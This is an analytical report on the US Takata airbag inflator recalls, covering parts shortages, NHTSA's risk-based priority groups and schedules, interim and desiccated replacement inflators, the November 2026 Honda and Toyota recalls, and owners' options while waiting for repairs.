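**Parts that fit only some cars.** Total output can be high while a particular part is scarce. If B₁, B₂ and so on are the backlogs for different types of inflator, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the monthly supplies of parts that fit them, the recall ends only when the slowest type is finished:

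T = the largest of B₁/s₁, B₂/s₂, ...

Suppose a recall covers two types of inflator, with 9 million of each still to replace. Factories make 2.4 million replacements a month for the first type and 400,000 for the second. Replacing the first type would take less than 4 months and the second 22.5, although dividing the total backlog by total output gives about 6.4 months. Factories could shorten the wait for the second type by switching lines from the first, but only after the retooling and validation that delayed Autoliv.

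These invented numbers illustrate a real imbalance. In October 2015, all four companies were supplying Takata with driver-side inflators, but only Daicel, ZF TRW and Takata itself were supplying passenger-side ones. More production at Autoliv would therefore not have directly shortened the wait for a passenger-side inflator.

R kept rising, although the formula treats it as fixed. The expansion of May 2016, spread evenly over the 43 months to December 2019, added 0.8 to 0.9 million US inflators a month, about as many as Takata had planned to make worldwide in October 2015. If the United States received 1.4 million kits a month, the new recalls would take about 60 percent of them, and the backlog would fall by only about half a million a month.

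The third amendment to NHTSA's order also extended the recalls to manufacturers that the May 2015 recalls had not affected (Federal Register, 2021). Their cars needed their own kits, so some of the design work had to start again.

Some replacement inflators were interim remedies that dealers would have to replace again, so factories had to make more inflators than the number originally recalled.

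### The dispute over the shortage

In the autumn of 2014 the companies and their critics gave very different accounts of the parts supply. In a November 5 letter to NHTSA, Honda (2014) reported "no significant shortage of parts to repair vehicles" so far. Nissan expected its existing stock to be enough for all its recalled cars in the high absolute humidity region. But Automotive Fleet cited media reports that many dealers lacked the parts for repairs they expected soon, and Consumers Union, an American consumer organization, cited reports that owners might have to wait months.

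When NHTSA demanded nationwide recalls that November, Takata also described a shortage, warning that a wider recall could cost lives by making replacements even scarcer, according to Insurance Journal. The warning had some basis, since sending parts elsewhere left fewer for drivers in humid Florida. But the shortage was also a convenient argument for Takata, which was resisting a nationwide recall, while Honda had reason to reassure its customers.

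In its statement, Honda was comparing its supply of parts with the number of customers who came in, while its critics were considering all the cars that needed repair. By October 30, its dealers had completed about 289,000 of the 5.05 million repairs in its recalls since 2013, or 5.7 percent. (A car with two recalled inflators can count twice.) Honda met with Takata every day, adjusted the weekly production schedule to the number of repairs in the previous week, and sent parts to dealers by air within 24 hours. With so few owners asking for repairs, a small but well-organized supply could meet nearly all the demand.

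Honda's dealers carried out 45,409 repairs in the week of November 18 to 24, according to a later letter from the company (Honda, 2014). That was about half of Takata's weekly capacity for all carmakers worldwide. Even at that pace, Honda would have needed about 100 weeks to complete the 4.6 million repairs that remained.

Some owners were probably already waiting for parts when Honda reported no significant shortage. The company had provided or paid for more than 3,000 loaner and rental cars in October and the first days of November. In his December testimony to Congress, Honda executive Rick Schostek described such cars as a service for customers whose vehicles dealers could not repair immediately (Honda, 2014).

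Honda changed its assessment within a month. On December 3, as it extended its driver-side campaign to the whole country, Honda (2014) told NHTSA that a parts shortage might occur. It had already had a few back-orders, which it resolved quickly. The company was negotiating with Autoliv and Daicel for more inflators and planned to concentrate its letters to owners on the areas of highest risk. Those letters affected how many people came in for repairs, so Honda could also limit a visible shortage by deciding whom to notify first.

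By October 2015 the carmakers, Takata and NHTSA all acknowledged a shortage of parts. Frank Borris, then NHTSA's acting head of enforcement, told a public meeting that month that the replacements still needed would not be available within the next six months.

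## Who was repaired first

NHTSA directed scarce replacement inflators first to the cars most likely to hurt someone. These were mainly older cars that came from hot, humid states and had a recalled inflator on the driver's side. In 2014 the agency did this by limiting many recalls to humid areas. In November 2015 it set separate parts deadlines for different groups of recalled vehicles. From May 2016 it also spread the recalls over several years, so some owners had no open recall until their turn came.

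### The regional recalls of 2014

The passenger-side recalls of 2014 covered only hot, humid areas such as Florida and the Gulf Coast. NHTSA's deputy administrator, David Friedman, defended this limit in *Statement of David J. Friedman* (2014), his testimony to a House subcommittee on December 3. He argued that a national recall of all Takata airbags would divert replacements "from areas where they are clearly needed, putting lives at risk." He also said the data did not support a national recall, because tests of passenger-side inflators from other parts of the country had produced no ruptures.

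Critics wanted an immediate nationwide recall. Senator Ed Markey said any of the airbags could be "a ticking time bomb," according to Fortune's *Takata warns about ability to fix deadly air bag flaw* (2014). Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, called the regional recalls "ludicrous and inappropriate" in PropertyCasualty360's *U.S. clashes with Japan's Takata on national air bag recall* (2014).

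The regional recalls also confused owners. NHTSA had let carmakers decide how and when to notify customers, who then received mixed messages, according to Claims Journal's *Federal Auto Safety Agency Wants Nationwide Recall of Takata Airbags* (2014). Carmakers also defined the region differently. Honda included California and all the Gulf Coast states, unlike the nine other carmakers, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2014) noted. NHTSA planned to make them use the same boundaries, according to CBS News' *NHTSA To Push For National Air Bag Recall*.

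Friedman was right that a national recall could not have helped everyone soon. PBS's *Takata fights nationwide recall exploding airbags* reported Takata's statement that a national recall would double the roughly 8 million vehicles already recalled. Carrier Management (2014) gave Takata's capacity as 350,000 kits a month. At that rate, with one kit per vehicle, repairing 8 million vehicles would have taken almost two years, and repairing 16 million would have taken almost four.

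But the shortage alone did not require a regional recall. NHTSA could have recalled the inflators nationwide and still reserved the first parts for humid states, as it did a year later. Without that priority, a national recall might well have sent parts to Denver while drivers in Miami waited. The agency's power to accelerate repairs came from a law passed in 2000, according to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015), but it had never used that power.

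### Ruptures outside the region

The regional recalls first proved too narrow for driver-side inflators. One ruptured in a 2007 Ford Mustang and injured the driver. The car had not been recalled because it was not in a designated high-humidity area, according to Automotive Fleet's *Government Pushes to Make Air Bag Recalls Nationwide*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Takata airbag recall expanded to more US vehicles* reported that NHTSA was acting on an injury in North Carolina and a death in California, both outside the area of the earlier recalls. "One can be an anomaly. Two becomes a trend," Friedman said. NHTSA therefore demanded a nationwide recall of driver-side inflators but left the passenger-side recalls regional.

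Takata disagreed, and its executive Hiroshi Shimizu told Congress that humid areas should remain the priority, according to WBUR (2014). The company had tested 1,000 inflators from outside those areas, and none ruptured. But at the rupture rates Takata later measured in its two middle humidity zones, a test of that size has a 57 to 72 percent chance of finding no ruptures.

A regional recall can also miss a car that spent years in Florida and then moved north. In December 2014 Friedman said that NHTSA was still evaluating the risk to people who traveled to humid regions. The 2015 order treated a car as a humid-region car if it was first sold or ever registered in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Mississippi, Texas or one of five US island territories. Carmakers could add other states.

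This rule covered most cars that had moved, but not a car kept in Florida but registered in a northern state. NHTSA was less concerned about winter visitors because it defined long-term exposure as mostly continuous over several years, not seasonal.

### The four groups of 2015

The Coordinated Remedy Order of November 2015 ranked vehicles by three main factors: the inflator's age, the car's exposure to high humidity, and the inflator's position. Age and humidity make a rupture more likely. Position matters mainly because, as Ridella explained, a moving car always has a driver but not always a passenger, and everyone killed up to then had been driving. Cars with recalled inflators on both sides ranked highest on this factor. Carmakers could also use their own test results and crash reports.

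The table combines the order's deadlines with Ridella's estimates of the size of each group.

| Priority group | Vehicles | Typical members | Enough parts by | Repairs finished by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 million | Model year 2008 or older, from the humid region, with a recalled inflator on the driver's side or both sides | March 31, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
| 2 | about 11 million | Other cars with a recalled driver-side inflator; humid-region cars with the passenger-side types that ruptured more often | September 30, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
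| 3 | about 2 million | Cars with only a passenger-side recall, either outside the humid region or with a type that ruptured less often | December 31, 2016 | December 31, 2017 |
| 4 | no count given | Cars with an interim remedy, which still needed a final one | no date | December 31, 2019 |

The repair dates were targets, but by the parts dates each carmaker had to have enough parts to fill its dealers' orders, though not necessarily one for every car. An owner in Group 3 might therefore wait nine months longer for parts than an owner in Group 1. NHTSA stressed that the groups ranked only relative risk and that every recalled inflator posed an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury.

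Because kits were specific to each model, NHTSA could not move them from low-risk cars to high-risk cars of a different model. But the ranking could determine which cars of the same model came first. For example, Group 1 included 2003 to 2007 Toyota Corollas only if they came from the humid region. The ranking could also influence which kits the factories made first. Some parts were so scarce in November 2015 that carmakers offered them only in the most dangerous part of the humid region.

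Honda's Accords and Civics from 2001 to 2003 were in Group 1 even if they had never been in a humid area, presumably because of the manufacturing defect in many of them.

### What ranking can achieve

A simple example shows how much difference a ranking can make. It uses these assumptions:

- The high-risk group has 5 million inflators, which rupture in 0.58 percent of deployments. The low-risk group has 10 million, which rupture in 0.056 percent. Takata measured these rates in its two most humid zones.
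- Five in every 1,000 airbags deploy each year. This figure is invented.
- Factories supply 1 million parts this month, and every part fits every car. Anyone who does not get one waits another year.
- If dealers serve owners in order of arrival, a third of the parts go to the high-risk group, in line with its share of the inflators.

The number of ruptures prevented in each group over the year is:

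ruptures prevented = N × d × p

N is the number of inflators replaced, d is the share of airbags that deploy in a year, and p is the share of deployments that end in a rupture. If the whole month's supply goes to the high-risk group, the replacements prevent an expected 1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.0058 = 29 ruptures a year.

| Allocation | Parts used, high-risk group | Parts used, low-risk group | Ruptures prevented |
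|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by risk | 1,000,000 | 0 | 29 |
| First come, first served | 333,000 | 667,000 | 11.5 |
| Ranked, but only 400,000 high-risk owners come in | 400,000 | 0 | 11.6 |
| The same, with the leftover parts released | 400,000 | 600,000 | 13.3 |

Ranking owners by risk prevents about 2.5 times as many ruptures as serving them in order of arrival. The ratio depends on the difference in risk between inflators. If low-risk inflators ruptured half as often as high-risk ones, ranking would prevent only 1.5 times as many. The invented deployment rate does not affect the ratio.

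The example also shows that ranking works only if enough high-risk owners come in. If only 400,000 come in and the remaining parts go unused, ranking has almost no advantage that month. Dealers can use those parts later, but in the meantime low-risk owners wait without any benefit to others.

### Recalls spread over several years

Under the amended consent order of May 2016, Takata had to file its defect information reports for the remaining inflators in five stages, beginning with the oldest cars in the most humid places. The schedule below, from NHTSA (2016), shows the newest model year covered in each zone for the first four filing dates.

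| Takata's filing date | Zone A (hot and humid) | Zone B (moderate) | Zone C (cooler and drier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2016 | 2011 | 2008 | 2004 |
| December 31, 2016 | 2012 | 2009 | 2008 |
| December 31, 2017 | 2013 | 2010 | 2009 |
| December 31, 2018 | all remaining | all remaining | all remaining |
| December 31, 2019 | interim remedies | interim remedies | interim remedies |

Ohio was in Zone B, so Takata did not file the defect report for 2010 cars there until December 2017. Before then, the owner of such a car could have an inflator that NHTSA already knew would be recalled but no right to a free replacement under these recalls.

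The delay was reasonable for most of the cars it affected. The oldest cars left out in May 2016 were roughly 4 years old in Zone A (model year 2012), 7 in Zone B (2009) and 11 in Zone C (2005). Dangerous degradation was estimated to take at least 6, 10 and 15 years in those zones, so most of these inflators probably still had a few years left. Takata also said it knew of no ruptures, on the road or in tests, among the inflators it was now agreeing to recall.

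*U.S. DOT Accelerates Replacements of Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2016) claimed that the schedule ensured inflators would be recalled and replacement parts available before they became a significant risk. This was probably too optimistic about the oldest cars. The first filing had no upper age limit, so a 2005 car in Florida could already be 11 years old when its recall began, and its parts might not be due until 2017.

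Carmakers could ask to postpone a filing but not to cancel it. They had to petition at least 120 days in advance and show that the inflators had not yet degraded dangerously, or would last long enough to make a later recall safe. NHTSA would refuse if any inflator of that type had ruptured on the road or in a test.

### The twelve groups of December 2016

By December 2016, carmakers had recalled 46 million inflators in 29 million US vehicles and replaced about 12.5 million of them. On December 9, NHTSA amended its Coordinated Remedy Order to include the new recalls. The agency used the three climate zones for recalls from 2016 onward and kept the older division into humid and other regions for the 2015 recalls.

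| Priority group | Vehicles | Enough parts and start of repairs by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Recalled May to December 2015, highest risk first | March 31, September 30 and December 31, 2016 |
| 4 to 6 | Recalled January to June 2016, highest risk first | March 31, June 30 and September 30, 2017 |
| 7 | Due for recall in January 2017, with any registration in Zone A | December 31, 2017 |
| 8 | Due for recall in January 2017, with no registration in Zone A | March 31, 2018 |
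| 9 | Due for recall in January 2018 | June 30, 2018 |
| 10 | Due for recall in January 2019 | March 31, 2019 |
| 11 | Interim remedy from a recall begun by the end of 2015, with any registration in Zone A | March 31, 2020 |
| 12 | All other cars with an interim remedy | September 30, 2020 |

The group numbers reflected the date of the recall as well as the risk. NHTSA considered Groups 4 and 5 about as urgent as Groups 1 and 2, yet the parts for Group 4 were due a year after those for Group 1. These owners had to wait longer because Takata had declared their inflators defective later.

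Zone A consisted of the old humid region plus California and South Carolina. NHTSA added the two states because of Exponent's research on how the propellant ages. A death that the earlier recalls had failed to prevent had also occurred in each state. The California death was one of the cases that led to the nationwide driver-side recall of 2014. In South Carolina, the Ford Ranger whose driver died in December 2015 was already under recall, but only for its passenger-side inflator.

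These deaths show that NHTSA first drew the humid region too narrowly and that tests had missed a dangerous type of inflator. The decision to rank may still have been right, because any ranking leaves some risk in the lower groups.

The amended order also dealt with a weakness in the original. Some carmakers did not know how many parts counted as a "sufficient supply," and some missed their deadlines or were late in telling NHTSA that they would. Others had enough parts but did not show this in NHTSA's online recall search, so owners did not know they could book a repair.

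Each carmaker had to certify by the deadline for each group that its supply was sufficient, but NHTSA still did not set a minimum number of parts. A responsible officer had to sign the carmaker's report under oath. The report had to explain how the carmaker had decided this, and give the number of parts at dealers, the number that dealers could get within 48 hours, and how that second number compared with the number of cars still needing repair. The carmaker had to update the online search within 24 hours of filing.

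A carmaker that expected a shortage had to request an extension under oath at least 45 days before the deadline. In May 2016, General Motors told NHTSA that it was having difficulty validating an alternative part and might miss the deadlines for Groups 2 and 3. In September, NHTSA gave extensions to General Motors, Ford and Daimler Vans.

For Groups 4 to 12, the order also set repair targets that rose each quarter after repairs began: 15 percent in the first quarter, 40 in the second, 60 in the fourth and 100 in the tenth. Groups 1 to 3 kept their target date of December 31, 2017. Carmakers could not delay the start of repairs to gain more time. On this schedule, the last repairs in Group 12 were due by the end of March 2023.

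### Owners told to wait

NHTSA defended making owners in the lower-priority groups wait for parts. In *Testimony Prepared for Deputy Administrator Heidi King* (2018), King acknowledged to a Senate subcommittee that waiting was "deeply frustrating" but argued that it made parts available immediately for the vehicles at greater risk.

This is a good argument when two cars need the same part, or when a factory has to choose which part to make first. It is weaker when a part fits only lower-ranked cars, or when higher-ranked owners are not coming in. The amended order allowed for this by letting a carmaker, with NHTSA's approval, start repairing a group early if it had enough parts and doing so would not reduce the supply for earlier groups.

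Each carmaker had written its own messages, and owners also could not easily learn how long they would have to wait, when a recall would cover their car, what to do if there was no part, or whether they would need a second repair. "Consumers are confused," NHTSA wrote in the amended order. NHTSA therefore required carmakers to coordinate further messages to owners with the agency and the Independent Monitor.

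## Replacements that had to be replaced

In the first years of the recall, many owners received new Takata inflators with the same defective design. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy because carmakers often had no other part that fit, and because a new inflator is safe for several years. These owners later had to return for a final remedy. Other cars received Takata inflators that contained a desiccant, and carmakers believed these inflators were safe. Honda recalled more than a million cars with them in 2019, and Toyota recalled more in November 2026.

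### Fitting the same design again

A Florida dealer that had no inflators of a different design could either return a car with its old inflator or install a new one of the same type. The new inflator protected the driver while other companies developed a lasting replacement, and it needed little engineering because Takata had already designed it for that airbag module.

Carmakers also kept putting inflators of this design in new cars. In 2016 Toyota was still building the 4Runner and the Lexus GX460 with passenger-side PSAN inflators that had no desiccant. Toyota stressed that the inflators were not under recall, but NHTSA's schedule required Takata to declare them defective by the end of 2018.

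Interim remedies postponed the demand on factories for final remedies but did not reduce it. Each one also required an extra inflator, a second notice to the owner and a second appointment at the dealer. Carmakers also had to work out which cars had received the interim inflators. Honda searched its dealers' warranty, repair and parts records, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-499*, and found that some of the inflators had been installed as ordinary service parts, outside any recall.

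### The recalls of interim remedies

NHTSA's schedule left interim remedies until last, but some carmakers started replacing them earlier. The table also includes the recalls of replacements that contained a desiccant.

| Recall | Size | What the earlier repair had fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota, December 2018 | 65,000 vehicles | new Takata inflators |
| Honda, March 2019 | about 1.2 million vehicles in North and Central America | Takata driver-side inflators with a desiccant |
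| Honda, mid-2019 | 1.6 million vehicles | new Takata inflators without a desiccant |
| Toyota, October 2019 | about 928,000 vehicles | inflators of the same design |
| TK Global, January 2020 | about 10 million inflators | inflators of the same design, for 14 carmakers |
| Toyota, November 2026 | 314,029 US vehicles | in some of the cars, Takata inflators with a desiccant |

Toyota's December 2018 recall covered Corollas, Sequoias, Tundras and Lexus SC 430s from model years 2002 to 2005. This time dealers fitted an inflator from another supplier, according to The Car Connection.

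Honda completed its required recalls six months early by recalling 1.6 million vehicles (Associated Press, *Honda to recall 1.6M vehicles, finish Takata recalls early*). By then it had recalled about 12.9 million vehicles, so about one in eight had to come back because of an interim remedy. Honda could start early because it had enough final remedies. Toyota also began its last phase ahead of schedule that October (Toyota, 2019), recalling 928,000 vehicles (*928,000 Toyota, Scion and Lexus Cars, Minivans, SUVs and Pickup Trucks*). Another 37,591 were in Canada, where final remedies had also become available (Toyota Canada, *Toyota is conducting final phase of safety recall*, 2019).

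The January 2020 figure of 10 million is the number of inflators that Takata produced for the US market as interim remedies. Carmakers never installed many of them, according to TK Global's *Defect Information Report for Driver and Passenger Side Airbag Inflators* (2020). Not all of them were new work for dealers, because several carmakers had already begun to replace them. Fiat Chrysler had started in 2015 and expected no further recalls, according to The Detroit News' *Takata air bags trigger recall of another 10 million US cars*, but Subaru announced a recall of roughly 500,000 vehicles the same day.

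TK Global knew of no ruptures among the interim remedies, either on the road or in tests of returned inflators. The share with the defect was unknown, and the company's report lists it as 1 percent only because NHTSA's online form required a number.

Takata made the inflators between January 2009 and March 2018, according to TK Global's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 20E-001* (2020). The oldest were 11 years old at the time of the recall, and in the hottest region the risk begins after six to nine years. But a part made in late 2014, when the shortage was at its worst, was only about five years old. For parts of that age, NHTSA's schedule left a small margin even in Florida.

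### Was it worth repairing cars twice?

A rough estimate can compare the ruptures that interim remedies prevented with the cost of the extra repairs. Suppose that 100,000 owners would otherwise have waited two years for a final remedy:

ruptures prevented = N × d × t × p

This is the formula from the earlier example on ranking, multiplied by t, the wait in years. The deployment rate is again an invented five per 1,000 a year, so the group has 1,000 deployments in two years. The table is based on the assumptions that the new inflators never rupture and that one rupture in ten is fatal, as NHTSA had found for drivers by 2015. Each extra part and repair is assumed to cost $200, which is also an invented figure.

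| Old inflators | Rupture rate | Ruptures prevented | Deaths prevented | Extra cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, second most humid zone | 0.056% | 0.6 | 0.06 | $360 million |
| Average, most humid zone | 0.58% | 5.8 | 0.6 | $34 million |
| One passenger-side type in a small car, most humid zone | 6.3% | 63 | 6.3 | $3.2 million |
| Honda and Acura driver-side inflators, 2001–2003 | up to 50% | up to 500 | up to 50 | from $400,000 |

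The small-car rate comes from TK Global (2019), which counted 201 ruptures in 3,174 tests. Inflators of the same type from full-size pickups in the same zone had no ruptures in 6,058 tests, because larger cabins stay cooler. The number of deaths in the small-car row is probably too high, since the passenger seat is often empty.

On these figures, interim remedies were clearly worthwhile in the most dangerous cars. For an average car in the humid zone, the cost is harder to justify by deaths alone, although ruptures also blind and disfigure survivors. In cooler states, most of the original inflators were still years from becoming dangerous, so an interim remedy added little safety. Carmakers evidently fitted some there anyway, since NHTSA created a priority group for cars that had interim remedies but had never been registered in the hot, humid zone.

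The estimates may be too high. TK Global counted 437 ruptures on the road worldwide among about 245 million Takata inflators produced without a desiccant, or fewer than two per million. Many of those inflators were too new or too far from the tropics to be dangerous, and some ruptures probably went unreported. Even so, the gap between this rate and the 58 per million implied by the table's second row suggests that the real benefit was smaller.

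Owners who never return for the second repair also reduce the benefit, because their interim remedy eventually becomes dangerous too. Let q be the share of owners who do return, and y the average number of years that the other cars stay in use after that point. If an aged interim remedy is as dangerous as the inflator it replaced, fitting it lowers the total risk only when:

t > (1 − q) × y

If 70 percent of owners return and the other cars stay in use for three years with dangerous inflators, fitting an interim remedy and waiting for the final one are equally safe when the wait is 0.9 years. Waiting would be safer if the final remedy were six months away, provided that the owners sent away came back, but the interim remedy would be safer if the wait were two years. In late 2014 Toyota expected suppliers to need at least a year to develop another inflator, so fitting interim remedies in Florida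 was a reasonable choice then. The case for fitting them weakened as competitors' inflators reached dealers.

### A replacement that failed early

In January 2019, a replacement inflator ruptured in a 2004 Honda Odyssey and injured the driver's arm, according to the Associated Press. The inflator contained a desiccant, which should have made a second repair unnecessary. Dealers had fitted inflators of this kind in recalls that began in 2014, so this one had probably been in the car for less than five years.

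Honda responded in March by recalling about 1.2 million vehicles from model years 2001 to 2016. *1.1 Million Hondas and Acuras Recalled Again to Replace Replacement Takata Airbag* (Cheromcha, 2019) gives 1.1 million, presumably the US share. The inflator was the driver-side PSDI-5D, which Honda had stopped buying from Takata in 2016.

Ordinary aging is a poor explanation for a rupture so soon, since even inflators without a desiccant usually last longer. Honda suspected a production fault but had not yet established a definitive cause. This type of inflator contained much more desiccant than others, and the desiccant apparently held too much moisture during assembly. A Honda spokesman told PropertyCasualty360 that sealing the inflator trapped this moisture inside, where it sped up the damage to the propellant (*Faulty air bag parts prompt Honda to recall 1 million cars*, 2019).

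If Honda was right, the rupture resulted from both a manufacturing fault and aging. The fault matters because NHTSA's timetable for interim remedies depended on inflators being properly made and aging at a predictable rate. An inflator that starts out wet can become dangerous years before its replacement is due. In December 2019, TK Global still maintained that no desiccated inflator had ruptured on the road because of propellant degradation, so it presumably attributed the Odyssey rupture to the manufacturing fault.

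When TK Global examined desiccated inflators from the field, it found other manufacturing faults, including damaged seals and missing components. It had no evidence that these had degraded the main propellant or made the inflators burn dangerously. But its forecasts described typical inflators and could not predict how often individual faults would shorten an inflator's life.

### NHTSA's decision not to recall desiccated inflators

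Takata had until the end of 2019 to show that its remaining desiccated inflators were safe. TK Global estimated that the company had produced about 56 million for the United States, nearly as many as all the inflators recalled there by then. They were not all alike:

| Main propellant | Front inflators | Side inflators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, the original PSAN formula | 4.8 million | 12.0 million | 16.8 million |
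| 2004L, with an improved binder | 39.0 million | none | 39.0 million |
| AMP, a later formula | 0.3 million | none | 0.3 million |

The binder holds the propellant together. According to TK Global, the better binder in 2004L protected the propellant more than a desiccant did. Side inflators in the seats also stay 10 to 14°C cooler than those in the steering wheel or dashboard. The 4.8 million front inflators with the original propellant were therefore the greatest concern.

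TK Global had examined more than 28,000 desiccated inflators from cars in use. Those with 2004L propellant showed no general degradation after eight years or more. The evidence for the original propellant was much weaker because the company had tested only a few such inflators, and they were too young for firm conclusions. The company relied on a computer model to forecast how long the inflators would last and cut off the forecasts at 30 years because they became less certain with time.

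TK Global concluded that the inflators did not pose an unreasonable risk from aging at that time. It did not judge whether they would last long enough, because it knew of no standard for how long an inflator should last. It recommended further testing of inflators from the field, although its funding was due to run out in mid-2021.

On May 7, 2020, NHTSA decided not to order a general recall. It cited industry research and said it would keep monitoring the inflators, according to the Associated Press's *US won't seek recall of millions of Takata air bag inflators* (2020). The exception was about 370,000 Volkswagens whose inflators might become risky within four years. Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020) reported that a testing group would track how the remaining inflators performed as they aged.

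The Center for Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA’s Decision not to Recall Dessicated Takata Airbags* (2020) criticized the government for withholding Takata's report when it arrived and not acknowledging that it had the data. The criticism had merit, because outsiders could not check the evidence before NHTSA made its decision. The decision also meant that millions of drivers would never learn that their cars had Takata inflators.

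However, a general recall of up to 56 million more inflators could have diverted parts and dealers' time from replacing the 12.8 million defective ones still in cars in November 2019. The desiccated inflators had a far better safety record, so monitoring them was reasonable as long as tests could detect degradation before it caused ruptures.

NHTSA later opened an engineering analysis of inflators containing a desiccant. CBT News' *NHTSA probe launched into 30 million more Takata airbags* put the number of these inflators at 30 million. The agency had identified no present safety risk but wanted to study their long-term safety further.

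### The recalls of November 2026

Monitoring led to new recalls six years later. On November 20, 2026, Honda announced a recall of 810,592 vehicles in the United States, and Toyota confirmed a recall of about 790,000 vehicles worldwide, including 314,029 in the United States. Toyota had filed its report with NHTSA on November 12, according to Daily Voice's *314K+ Toyota, Lexus Vehicles Recalled Over Air Bag Inflators* (2026). NHTSA called both recalls "proactive." Neither company knew of a rupture in the affected vehicles, and all 28 confirmed US deaths involved inflators without a desiccant, according to The Business Times.

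Honda's monitoring had detected possible propellant degradation in certain inflators from hot, humid places. ConsumerAffairs' *Toyota recalls more than 314,000 vehicles over potentially deadly airbag defect* reported that Toyota had studied its inflators since 2016 without finding measurable deterioration. Toyota recalled them because they were approaching the end of their estimated safe life.

Honda's recall covers certain cars from model years 2012 and 2013 with affected inflators on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both. It applies to cars first sold or ever registered in nine states (Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and Texas) and five island territories, according to EconoTimes' *Honda Recalls 810,592 U.S. Vehicles in Takata Inflator Action* (2026). Potter adds North Carolina and Tennessee and omits California, probably by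 mistake, because the EconoTimes list matches both the one in The Business Times and the hot, humid Zone A that NHTSA defined in 2016. Toyota named no states, so its recall presumably applies nationwide.

Some of Toyota's inflators were replacements from an earlier recall, as WFTV's *Recall alert* (2026) also reported, citing NHTSA. The mix of models suggests that most were replacements. About 269,000 of the 314,029 US vehicles are Corollas, Tundras, Sequoias and Lexus SC430s from model years 2002 to 2010. Toyota had already recalled many vehicles of these models for inflators without a desiccant, so the ones with a desiccant were probably fitted later. Most of the other vehicles are 4Runners and Lexus GX460s from 2016 and 2017, which may still have had their original inflators.

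Under NHTSA's program, only a replacement without a desiccant counted as an interim remedy. Toyota owners whose replacement contained a desiccant therefore probably had no reason to expect another repair. Honda has not reported that any of its recalled inflators came from earlier repairs, and the narrow range of model years suggests they were original parts.

The Honda cars were 13 or 14 years old, well past the age at which inflators without a desiccant become dangerous in the same region. The desiccant seems to have delayed the damage by several years, although differences between inflator types may explain part of the delay.

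Both companies announced the recalls before they had the parts. Toyota expected replacement inflators by early 2027 and planned to write to owners between December 28 and January 11, according to DNA India's *Toyota recalls 314,029 vehicles over airbag rupture risk; check 7 affected models*. Honda gave no date for its parts. It planned to send owners a first letter about the risk on December 18 and another once the final remedy was available, according to ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026).

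## Cars that stayed in use without a repair

Most American owners seem to have kept driving while they waited for a replacement inflator. They could also keep the front passenger seat empty, have a dealer switch off the passenger airbag, use a loan car, or leave the car parked. But only some dealers would switch off an airbag, few owners received loan cars, and many people could not do without a car for months. In France a decade later, carmakers told owners to stop driving immediately, and some of those owners waited weeks for a repair.

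### Advice to American owners

In its *Takata Air Bag Recalls FAQs* (2016), NHTSA avoided answering the question of whether a recalled car was safe to drive. Instead, it advised worried owners to ask their dealer for a loan car and said it would have the riskiest inflators replaced first.

In *Closing Remarks*, NHTSA's head, Rosekind (2015), told a public meeting that ruptures were not common even among the highest-risk inflators. He added that the odds were still "unacceptably high" and that some people might prefer to park their car until it was fixed. His claim that ruptures were uncommon proved wrong for the 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras that had a manufacturing defect, and in 2016 NHTSA told their owners not to drive them.

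Toyota's advice depended on where the car had been. For cars that had been in the humid region, Toyota's *Safety Recall E04* (2015) instructed owners not to let anyone sit in the front passenger seat until a dealer had replaced the inflator. It told owners who would not follow the instructions in their letter not to drive the car at all. For the same models elsewhere, Toyota's *Safety Recall DSF (D3F)* (2015) only recommended that passengers sit in the back.

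Owners outside the humid region waited longer for parts. Parts for 2003 and 2004 Corollas reached Florida in late June 2014, New York in late April 2015 and Ohio in late September 2015, according to Toyota (2019). Test failures delayed some parts further. BMW was due to have enough of one driver-side inflator by March 31, 2016, but NHTSA extended the deadline to August 31 after the supplier's alternative failed in testing (NHTSA's *Vehicles Affected*).

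Keeping the passenger seat empty cost nothing, and it was easy for people who usually drove alone. But it did not protect the driver, and everyone known to have been killed by the airbags in the United States by then had been driving.

### Switching off the passenger airbag

In June 2014, Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda told their dealers in Japan to disable passenger airbags and to warn owners not to use the front passenger seat. Toyota made a similar offer in the United States four months later, according to The Edge Markets. Honda had not yet decided whether to warn American owners about the seat, and Mazda had no plan to disable airbags there.

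NHTSA allowed Toyota to disable airbags only in the humid region. If a dealer there had no part and the owner agreed, a technician disabled the passenger airbag and hung a tag on the glove box warning people not to use that seat. The owner had to come back when the part arrived. Toyota paid dealers for 0.3 hours of labor and up to 25 cents' worth of electrical tape and zip ties. Replacing the inflator took 0.9 to 1.2 hours.

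Toyota ended the offer on February 23, 2015, because it had enough parts for the humid-region cars then under recall. It asked owners whose airbags had been disabled to return promptly.

Toyota needed permission because the U.S. Code bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making safety equipment inoperative if it was installed to meet a federal standard. They may do so if they reasonably believe that nobody will use the vehicle while the equipment is inoperative, and the government can grant exemptions. NHTSA has explained that the ban also covers work on used vehicles, and that airbags are one way of meeting the federal standard for protecting occupants in a crash.

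An exemption in eCFR's *Make Inoperative Exemptions* (1997) lets dealers and repairers install an on-off switch for an airbag. The switch must have a light that shows when the airbag is off, and the installer must report the work to NHTSA (NHTSA, 1997). The owner needs NHTSA's approval first, and the vehicle must have been built before September 1, 2015, according to Digital Dealer's *NHTSA Finalizes Air Bag On-Off Switch Rule* (2012).

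The federal ban does not mention owners who disable their own airbags, but the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles told the public that disabling an airbag was "illegal and unsafe."

Disabling the passenger airbag added little if people obeyed the tag and left the seat empty. If someone sat there anyway, disabling it protected them from fragments but left them without an airbag in a crash. Rosekind accepted this for passenger airbags, provided that the repair shop put a warning sticker on the dashboard. He said owners should never disable a driver's airbag, since someone has to sit in the driver's seat.

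### Loan cars

A loan car was the best option for most owners because it removed the risk and let them keep driving. NHTSA recommended that owners ask for one, but Rosekind acknowledged that the agency could not order carmakers to provide them.

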